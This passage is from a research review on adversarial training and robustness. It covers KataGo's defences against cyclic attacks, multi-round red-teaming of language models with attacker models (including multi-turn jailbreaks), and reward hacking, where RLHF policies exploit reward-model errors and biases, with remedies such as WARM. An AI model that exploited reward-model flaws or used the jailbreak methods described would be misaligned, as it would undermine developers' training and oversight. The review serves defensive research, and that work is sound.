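The figure of 5% for the new attacker's compute compares its 1,401 GPU-days with a total of 28,296 for the defender, but 21,681 of those went into the original KataGo. Training the defenders over nine rounds took 282 GPU-days, a fifth of what the new attacker used. Most of the compute in those rounds went into finding attacks to train on, with 18 times as much used to train attackers as to train defenders. Training the attacker was also the main use of compute in Adv-RM.

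The defenders did more than memorise games. They won new games against old attackers, resisted one cyclic attack they had not seen before, and made winning harder for later attackers. But they did not learn the general idea, which a person can pick up from a few examples. The attackers varied the size of the ring, its position on the board and the shape of the group inside it. These differences are minor to a Go player, who can use the same defence against all of them, but the networks had to learn it again for each variant.

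### KataGo's defences since 2024

In his interview with Go Magic, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, thanks to more hand-made examples. But he considers the underlying problem unsolved, because rare combinations of features can still make the network fail on a large ring.

Lantz's *go lives*, an August 2026 interview with the Go teacher Nate Morse, describes an online community that is still collecting positions KataGo misjudges so that KataGo can train on them. In 2026 KataGo also gained networks based on transformers, the architecture behind language models. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement from a Go analysis service, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights. That improvement is in ordinary play, and the new architecture alone is unlikely to remove the weakness to cyclic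 attacks. Tseng and colleagues had trained their own transformer-based Go program with no defence against these attacks, and a cyclic attacker beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

Tseng and colleagues suggest that, because any single attack is easy to defend against, a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, provided that someone finds a much more efficient way to generate them. Wu's account gives a reason to doubt this, because the relevant features of a position include the size of each group, its remaining empty points and how several groups interact, and the number of combinations grows too fast for examples to cover. The levelling-off after round 4 fits Wu's view better, but all nine attackers descended from one original, so a more varied collection might have helped more.

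### Multi-round red-teaming of language models

Red-teaming a language model means searching for prompts that make it misbehave. Several groups have done this over multiple rounds, with one language model attacking another. The target is the model that answers the prompts, not a reward model, although a reward model or similar judge usually determines which attacks succeeded.

An early example, *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), trained an attacker and a target language model against each other over four rounds. The attacker wrote prompts similar to those that had worked in the previous round. One reward model scored the target's answers for safety and another scored them for helpfulness. Prompts that drew unsafe answers became training data for the attacker, and answers that were both safe and helpful became training data for the target. After the fourth round, the target's rate of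 unsafe answers on benchmarks of adversarial prompts had fallen by up to 84.7%.

The benchmark prompts did not come from the attacker, so this drop suggests that the target learned something that generalizes. But fixed prompts cannot be tailored to the target's remaining weaknesses. In the last round, Ge and colleagues saw no significant further change in safety on the attacker's own prompts. The target may have become robust, or the attacker, which imitates its past successes, may have stopped producing new kinds of attack.

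Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MTSA*, trained an attacker that spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation. Its average success rate against the same six language models was 58% after the first round of training, 61% after the second and 64% after the third. Four of the six models had not been targets in training, and the attacker improved against all four between the first and last rounds. The later attackers had therefore learned more than the weaknesses specific to their current target. Similarly, in Go, the ninth attacker won 36% of games against KataGo's December 2023 version at 4,096 visits, although it had never trained against that version.

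The most detailed comparison of old and new attacks comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution*. Their defender is a small model that reads each prompt, looks up similar past attacks and writes a short safety note for the target to read first. Over four rounds, both the attacker and the defender improved steadily against fixed opponents. Zhang and colleagues then tested the final defender on prompts that had all succeeded against undefended targets. Averaged over three targets, the success rates were:

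- 6.5% for attack methods that the training had drawn on
- 10.3% for the attacker that had trained alongside the defender
- 18.1% for an attack method absent from training

The defence stopped more than four fifths of the unfamiliar attacks. Further training on another set of new attack methods cut their success rate from 7.4% to 1.8%, while the success rate of older methods stayed about the same.

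These results look much better than those from Go, partly because the test was easier. The prompts had to work against undefended targets, and nobody trained a new attacker against the finished defender. Defender 9 would also have looked robust in a test like this, since it lost only 5% of games to an attacker from a separate project. The language models may also be more robust than the Go defenders, because a pretrained language model can often recognize a harmful request in an unfamiliar disguise, whereas KataGo's network had no concept of a ring for training to build on.

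Zhang and colleagues argue that attackers trained in a closed loop become repetitive, so they gave theirs a library of attack methods from other research. Without the library, the attacker's success rate fell by an average of 36.5 percentage points. An attacker limited to methods it finds itself may stop succeeding long before the defender is robust.

### Exact outcomes and judged labels

The rules of Go determine who wins, so each win by an attacker is a real failure of the defender, and the training labels are correct and require no annotation. Even so, one attacker exploited a loophole in its training by dragging games out to the move limit, where the system scored the unfinished board. Tseng and colleagues stopped the stalling by counting such games as losses, with an extra penalty. The fix was simple because the rules already defined a win.

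Labels for a language model's responses depend on which judge assigns them. Zhang and colleagues scored the same attacks with two automatic judges. One classed 75% of attacks by a method called ActorAttack as successful, and the other 41%. When they trained against a single judge, the attacker could earn high rewards with prompts that no longer asked for the original harmful content, and a defender trained only on harmful requests could succeed by giving the same refusal every time. Zhang and colleagues countered the first problem by requiring each prompt to stay close to the original request, and the second by adding harmless questions to the training.

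A grid of rounds and attackers is harder to interpret for a reward model because a judge supplies the labels. If a new attacker's success rate rises, the reward model may have become easier to exploit, or the attacker may have found responses that the judge wrongly marks as bad. If the rate falls, the reward model may have improved, or it may now miss the same flaws as the judge. A second judge not used in training would help distinguish these explanations.

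Tseng and colleagues regard Go as a favourable setting for defence and expect robustness to be harder elsewhere. Go's exact labels and limited choice of moves support that view. But a reward model rarely faces an attack as strong as those in Go. The new attacker that won 81% of its games took 1,401 GPU-days to train, whereas policy training in Adv-RM took eight. A KL penalty also usually restrains the policy. The hardware and the models differ too much for an exact comparison. Still, a defence that only makes attacks require more training may be enough for a reward model if policy training ends before the policy finds the next variant.

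## Early stopping and weight averaging in classifiers and reward models

Finding new attacks to train on takes a lot of compute. In Adv-RM, training the attacker takes six times as much as training the reward model. Early stopping and weight averaging take much less, since they mostly reuse checkpoints that training already produces. In image classifiers, both recover much of the robustness lost to overfitting. Both are also used for reward models, where they help against errors that arise by chance in one training run but not against errors that every run learns from the same data.

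### Early stopping compared with other remedies

Rice and colleagues tried several standard remedies for overfitting on a ResNet-18 trained with PGD on CIFAR-10, and tuned the strength of each. Two of them, ℓ1 and ℓ2 regularization, penalize large parameters. Cutout blanks out a square of each training image, and mixup blends pairs of images and their labels. The last remedy uses an ordinary classifier to label 500,000 unlabelled photographs, then adds them to the training data. The table gives robust test error in percent.

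| Remedy | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on validation images | 46.7 | 46.9 (the checkpoint chosen) |
| ℓ1 regularization | 48.6 | 53.0 |
| ℓ2 regularization | 46.4 | 55.2 |
| Cutout | 46.7 | 48.8 |
| Mixup | 46.3 | 49.1 |
| Extra unlabelled images | 40.2 | 47.1 |

One experiment on early stopping in adversarial training used 1,000 held-out training images to choose a checkpoint. These images were attacked throughout training, and the checkpoint with the lowest error on them was kept. With so few images, each error estimate is uncertain by about 1.6 percentage points, yet the chosen checkpoint was only 0.2 points worse than the best one. The method probably works this well because every checkpoint is tested on the same images, which cancels much of the uncertainty when checkpoints are compared.

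The first four alternatives all ended with an error of 48.8% or higher. Combining them with early stopping would have gained at most 0.4 points. When Rice and colleagues made these remedies strong enough to prevent the late rise in error, the network could no longer fit the data well.

Extra images were the exception, with robust error varying widely from epoch to epoch. Its standard deviation over the last five epochs was 4.3 points, which Rice and colleagues attribute to unstable training, not overfitting. Sampling error on 10,000 test images is only about half a point, so these are real differences between checkpoints. A validation set should be able to find a checkpoint close to the best one, which had a robust error of 40.2%.

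Early stopping has two drawbacks. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) points out that the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy often doesn't have the best clean accuracy. Early stopping also halts training before the network has finished learning. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), Wu, Xia and Wang found that an early-stopped network resisted attacks on only about 60% of its training images, about 20 points lower than at the end of training. Part of that later gain is memorization, but a method that lets training continue safely might keep the useful part.

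An early checkpoint can also serve as a teacher. Lee and Chung trained new networks on the predictions of an earlier network with the same architecture. Using that network's most robust checkpoint reduced overfitting in the new network, while using its last checkpoint made overfitting worse.

### Averaging the parameters of one training run

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network's parameters, θ̄, and updates it after every training step:

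θ̄ ← τθ̄ + (1 − τ)θ

Here θ is the current parameters and τ is slightly below 1. Training continues on θ as usual, and developers use θ̄ as the final network. The average mostly reflects the last 1/(1 − τ) steps. With τ = 0.999, that is about 1,000 steps, or ten epochs of CIFAR-10 with 512 images per step.

Gowal, Qin and colleagues tested weight averaging in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020). Averaging raised robust accuracy by 1.41 points without extra data and by 0.73 points with it. The averaged network also stayed near its peak for about 25 epochs, so the exact stopping point mattered less.

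The gain has two main explanations. One is that averaging finds flatter minima, and the other is that θ̄ acts like an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are averaged. If the network's output changes almost linearly between nearby checkpoints, averaging their parameters gives nearly the same output as averaging their predictions. Averaging the predictions corrects mistakes that only a few checkpoints make.

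Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) found direct support for the ensemble explanation in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*. They compared three checkpoints with similar robust accuracy from one run. On the 10,000 test images, each checkpoint made an average of 888 errors that neither of the others made. The run used CutMix, which replaces part of each training image with part of another. CutMix prevented robust overfitting in their experiments.

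Averaging helps less when the later checkpoints are worse, because the average includes them. Ordinary random crops do not prevent overfitting, and with them the best τ was 0.9925, which averages over little more than one epoch. With CutMix, robust accuracy kept rising as τ increased. The table shows robust accuracy in percent for a Wide ResNet, with early stopping in every case.

| Changes to training images | Without averaging | With averaging |
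|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3 | 49.7 |
| Random crops | 53.7 | 54.4 |
| CutMix | 52.5 | 57.5 |

CutMix did slightly worse than random crops when weights were not averaged, but 3 points better when they were. This explains why Rice and colleagues saw so little benefit from cutout and mixup, which they tested without averaging. With a larger network and averaging, CutMix reached 60.1%, compared with 57.2% for random crops.

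Rebuffi and colleagues conclude that averaging helps most when overfitting is mild. The first row of the table doesn't fit this well, because the network trained on unchanged images should overfit most, yet it gained more from averaging than the other two networks. Averaging may therefore help in two ways, by combining good checkpoints and by smoothing out a badly unstable run.

Weight averaging also works alongside softer labels. In *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening* (2021), Chen, Zhang and colleagues combined averaging with training on an earlier network's predictions. Robust accuracy rose by 0.2 to 2.0 points across several datasets and attacks, and clean accuracy by 3.7 to 6.7 points. These gains came from the combination, so they do not show how much averaging contributed. Chengyu Dong and colleagues later found that the combination no longer consistently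 prevented overfitting when they changed the averaging settings. Better-tuned soft labels kept the late drop in robust accuracy close to zero under the same changes.

### Training against perturbed parameters

Wu, Xia and Wang's method, adversarial weight perturbation, attacks the network's parameters as well as its images. It looks for parameters θ that solve

min over θ of max over v of L(θ + v), with ‖v_l‖ ≤ γ‖θ_l‖ for every layer l

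where L is the loss on attacked training images and v is a change to the parameters. The limit γ is typically 0.5% or 1% of the size of each layer's parameters. Each training step has three parts:

1. Attack the images with PGD as usual.
2. Move the parameters a short distance in the direction that most raises the loss on those attacked images.
3. Compute the training update at the moved parameters, apply it, and undo the move.

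The network can then achieve a low loss only if the loss is also low for nearby parameters. Memorizing one image often depends on precise parameter values, so this requirement should make memorization harder. Random changes to the parameters had almost no effect until they were so large that they damaged training, so the direction of the change matters. The method adds about 8% to training time.

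The table gives robust accuracy in percent for a ResNet-18 at its best and last checkpoints.

| Dataset and limit | PGD training, best to last | With parameter perturbation, best to last |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 52.8 to 44.4 | 55.4 to 54.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 27.2 to 20.8 | 30.7 to 30.3 |
| SVHN, ℓ∞ | 53.4 to 44.5 | 59.1 to 55.9 |
| SVHN, ℓ2 | 66.9 to 65.0 | 72.6 to 67.7 |

On CIFAR-10, the late drop shrank from 8.4 points to 0.7, and the best checkpoint also improved, which early stopping cannot achieve. But on SVHN with the ℓ2 limit, the drop grew from 1.8 points to 4.8, even though both checkpoints improved. Stutz and colleagues therefore say that the method reduces robust overfitting but does not avoid it, and that early stopping is still necessary.

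Parameter perturbation raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.4 points for PGD training and 3.1 for TRADES, but by only 0.5 for a method that already used extra unlabelled images. Weight averaging also helped less when extra data was available. Both techniques seem to partly make up for a shortage of data.

### Added and generated images

Extra images help only if they are relevant to the original task. Gowal and colleagues ranked unlabelled photographs by how confidently a classifier assigned them to a CIFAR-10 class and added the highest-ranked ones. Robust accuracy was 57.3% with 200,000 added images, 59.1% with 500,000 and 58.9% with a million. The last half million were less relevant and slightly reduced robustness. The best mix was three original images for every seven added ones.

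Generative models removed the need to search for suitable photographs. The table shows how much this has improved robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. The CutMix row comes from Rebuffi and colleagues, and the others come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests robust classifiers with AutoAttack. The Wide ResNets have 70 layers, except for the last, which has 94.

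| Year | Added training images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | None | 57.1% |
| 2021 | None, with CutMix | 60.1% |
| 2021 | 1 million generated | 64.2% |
| 2021 | 100 million generated | 66.1% |
| 2023 | 50 million generated | 70.7% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated | 73.7% |

The number of images is only part of the explanation. The 2023 network used half as many generated images as the best 2021 network and still scored 4.6 points higher. Its images came from a better generative model, although other details of training also changed.

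The 2024 result comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). It still ranked first when *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) listed the rankings in June 2026. The 98 CIFAR-10 networks that *VanillaBench* (2026) took from the leaderboard a month later all dated from 2024 or earlier. Research has continued outside the rankings. For example, *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) improves robustness by also training the classifier's internal representations to match those of an image generator. But the leading network still has a clean accuracy of 93.7%, and it classifies 20% of test images correctly only when they are not attacked.

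Lee and Chung's 2026 learning curves show that robust overfitting still occurs in ordinary adversarial training. Published curves show no sign of it with very large datasets. Rebuffi and colleagues found that it disappeared when they added 500,000 photographs, and Wang and colleagues found the same with generated images. The leaderboard does not include learning curves, so we can't tell from it whether the 300-million-image network would eventually deteriorate.

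Large datasets also change what an epoch means. In Wang and colleagues' 400-epoch runs, the network was trained on 20 million images in total, so with a set of 20 million generated images, it used each one less than once on average. Most developers train reward models with similarly few passes over the data.

### When to stop training a reward model

Many developers train a reward model for only one epoch, because further passes over the data sometimes make the model worse. In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao attribute this decline to comparisons that occur rarely.

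Suppose people would prefer response A to response B 70% of the time, but the dataset contains only one comparison of the two, which A won. The correct difference between their scores is 0.85. But the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so each further pass over the data pushes the scores further apart. At a difference of 3, the reward model gives A a 95% chance of being preferred, based on a single comparison. If the dataset contained 100 comparisons, about 30 would favour B and stop the difference from growing.

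Iterative data smoothing changes the labels during training. After each epoch, the label y, which starts at 1 for the preferred response, becomes

y ← (1 − β)y + βp

where p is the probability that the reward model currently gives to that preference, and β sets how fast the label moves. With β = 0.5 and p = 0.6, the label drops from 1 to 0.8. If p then rises to 0.65, the next label is 0.73. The label and the prediction soon meet, and the reward model has no more reason to become certain. For frequently compared pairs, the reward model learns the right difference before the labels have moved far. The method resembles the running-average penalty that reduced robust overfitting in classifiers, since both discourage a network from becoming more certain than its evidence allows.

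A one-epoch rule is cruder than the early stopping that Rice and colleagues used, because it fixes the stopping point without using a validation set. It also limits repetition only if the dataset contains each example once. If a developer includes ten copies of each of 1,000 exploits to give them more weight, the model trains on each exploit ten times in a single epoch.

### When to stop training the policy

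In policy training, the reward model stays fixed and the policy overfits to the reward model's errors. Stopping before overoptimization sets in keeps the policy from exploiting those errors, but it doesn't change the reward model. The next policy, or the same policy with more training, can exploit it just as easily.

Developers cannot use the reward to decide when to stop, because it rises throughout training. They need a separate measure, such as human comparisons or a second reward model trained on different data, which Bai and colleagues used at Anthropic. Measures from inside the policy may also help. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the total size of the activations entering and leaving the policy's last layer. The difference grew during policy training, most of all for responses that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward model.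 They used the difference as a penalty during training, in a method called EPPO, but developers could also use it to decide when to stop.

### WARM

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, applied weight averaging to reward models. They start several reward models from the same pretrained network, fine-tune them with different settings, and average their parameters into one model:

θ_WARM = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_M) / M

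The classifier experiments described above average checkpoints from one run, whereas WARM averages the weights of the final models from separate runs. These final models can differ more than checkpoints do, so averaging can remove more of their individual errors. The result is a single network that takes the same compute to run as one of the originals, while an ensemble that averages scores would have to run all M models on every response. In summarization tests, a policy trained against WARM won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained against a single reward model.

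When Ramé and colleagues reversed a quarter of the training labels, WARM's averaged model also memorized the reversed labels less than an ensemble of the same models did.

A simplified two-layer network shows why. Suppose one parameter detects a feature of the response and another adds it to the score. Both are 1 in runs that learned to use the feature and 0 in the others. If one run in five learned it, averaging the five scores gives the feature a weight of 0.2. Averaging the parameters makes each of them 0.2, so the feature's weight is their product, 0.04. A feature that every run learned keeps its weight of 1 under both methods, whether it is a sign of quality or an exploit.

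Miao and colleagues later compared EPPO with baselines including WARM. The policies were based on Llama 3 8B, and GPT-4 judged the responses. The table shows EPPO's win rate against each baseline, so a lower number means a stronger baseline.

| Baseline | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | AlpacaFarm | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 76% | 78% | 68% | 66% |
| One reward model and a KL penalty | 59% | 46% | 51% | 57% |
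| Ensemble, average score | 64% | 66% | 57% | 52% |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 48% | 63% | 45% | 56% |
| WARM | 56% | 57% | 53% | 43% |

WARM appears clearly better than a single reward model and somewhat better than averaging scores. Its advantage over a simple KL penalty is large only on summaries, the task Ramé and colleagues tested it on. The comparison is indirect, because the baselines were not tested against each other, but it suggests that the 79.4% win rate overstates what WARM adds to a well-regularized policy on other tasks.

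The benefit of averaging also depends on which models are averaged. In the AlpacaFarm simulation, averaging the parameters of reward models from successive retraining rounds gave no clear gain over using the latest model alone.

### A bias that WARM did not remove

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, tested WARM on an error that every averaged model shares. They trained a policy to write two kinds of response when a prompt contained "can you": good ones that mention "AI" and poor ones that do not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the policy's responses by helpfulness and harmlessness. When two responses were otherwise similar, it preferred the one without "AI" 79% of the time, so it did not favour the word itself.

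The preference labels were reasonable, but a reward model trained on them still learned to reward the word "AI". In 41.2% of the preference pairs, only the preferred response contained the word, while in 0.1% only the rejected response did. Policy training with this reward model then raised the share of responses containing "AI" from 19% to 100%.

With WARM, the share also reached 100%. It rose much faster than with InfoRM and RRM, two methods that try to remove irrelevant features from the reward. With those methods, the share peaked at 59% and 67%, but quality was lower, as their policies won at most 64% and 70% of comparisons with the original policy, while WARM's won more than 90%. As averaging should, WARM preserved whatever the training data consistently supported, which in this dataset included the word "AI".

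The policy in this experiment was built to link the word with quality, and nobody knows how often such links arise naturally. The reward model was also only part of the cause. When Hahm and colleagues picked the best of several responses using outside reward models that did not favour "AI", the word still became more common, because the policy's good responses contained it. To isolate the reward model's effect, they trained ordinary policies against reward models that had learned the bias. At the checkpoint with the highest win rate, the share of responses mentioning "AI" had risen from 10% to 21% for one policy and from 11% to 15% for another. The reward model's bias was therefore enough to make the word more common, but by much less than in the original experiment.

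Retraining worked better than averaging, but it took several rounds. Hahm and colleagues added comparisons of each new policy's responses and trained the reward model again. The bias grew just as fast in the second and third rounds, more slowly in the fourth, and far less in the fifth. By then, both responses in most of the new pairs contained "AI", so the word's presence could not explain which one the judge preferred in those pairs. Quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round.

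### Errors that differ and errors that are shared

Two reward models trained on the same data in a different order can give some responses very different scores, and Adv-RM finds exploits by searching for such responses. Averaging several reward models should reduce the errors behind these differences, so developers could probably remove many Adv-RM exploits this way without collecting any, although an attacker could then search for weaknesses in the average.

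Averaging can correct an error only if enough of the models avoid it. If people reward sycophancy, excessive length or confident factual errors when they compare responses, every reward model trained on those comparisons will learn to reward them too, so averaging the models won't correct this. The closest case in image classification is the set of training images that all of Lee and Chung's ResNet-18 networks got wrong.

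Averaging is therefore more promising against memorized exploits than against unfamiliar ones. Reward models usually differ in how they memorize a mislabelled response, so averaging them dilutes the effect. But if a thousand stored exploits all lack punctuation, every model will learn the same narrow rule, and the average will be as vulnerable to random text as the individual models.

### Choosing validation data

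Early stopping works for classifiers partly because the validation test closely matches the final test, since both run the same attack from scratch on new images. For a reward model, the developer has to choose what goes in the validation set, and that choice can change which checkpoint looks best.

The numbers in the next table are invented. Developers retrain a reward model on unpunctuated responses and save four checkpoints. They then measure how often each checkpoint ranks the worse response higher in three kinds of response pairs.

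| Training steps | Ordinary responses | Unpunctuated responses to new prompts | Responses with random text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 31% | 30% | 42% |
| 500 | 29% | 12% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 28% | 5% | 44% |
| 2,000 | 30% | 3% | 58% |

Developers who validated on ordinary responses would select the checkpoint at 1,000 steps. With new unpunctuated responses, they would select the last checkpoint, since the reward model keeps getting better at handling the exploit it trained on. Only the random text, which was absent from training, shows that the model has become more vulnerable to other exploits since step 500. The last checkpoint is the right choice if developers expect the next policy to repeat the old exploit, but a policy adapts, and it would get more reward for random text from the last checkpoint than from the one at step 500.

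In Tamber and colleagues' experiments, validation loss on ordinary comparisons favoured medium-strength adversarial training, although strong training made the reward model much harder to attack. A validation set that included attacks would probably have favoured strong training.

Once developers use random text to choose a checkpoint, it no longer counts as an unseen exploit. They need at least three groups of exploit types: one for training, one for choosing the checkpoint and one for the final test. The number of types matters more than the number of examples, because a thousand responses with random text give a precise estimate for random text but almost no information about made-up citations.

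Stored exploits also go out of date. The equivalent of rerunning PGD would be to train a new attacker against every checkpoint. With Adv-RM, this would take 1,920 GPU hours for ten checkpoints, compared with 32 to train the reward model. It would take less compute to test all the checkpoints on several types of stored exploit and on quick text-editing attacks, then train a new attacker against only the best two or three.
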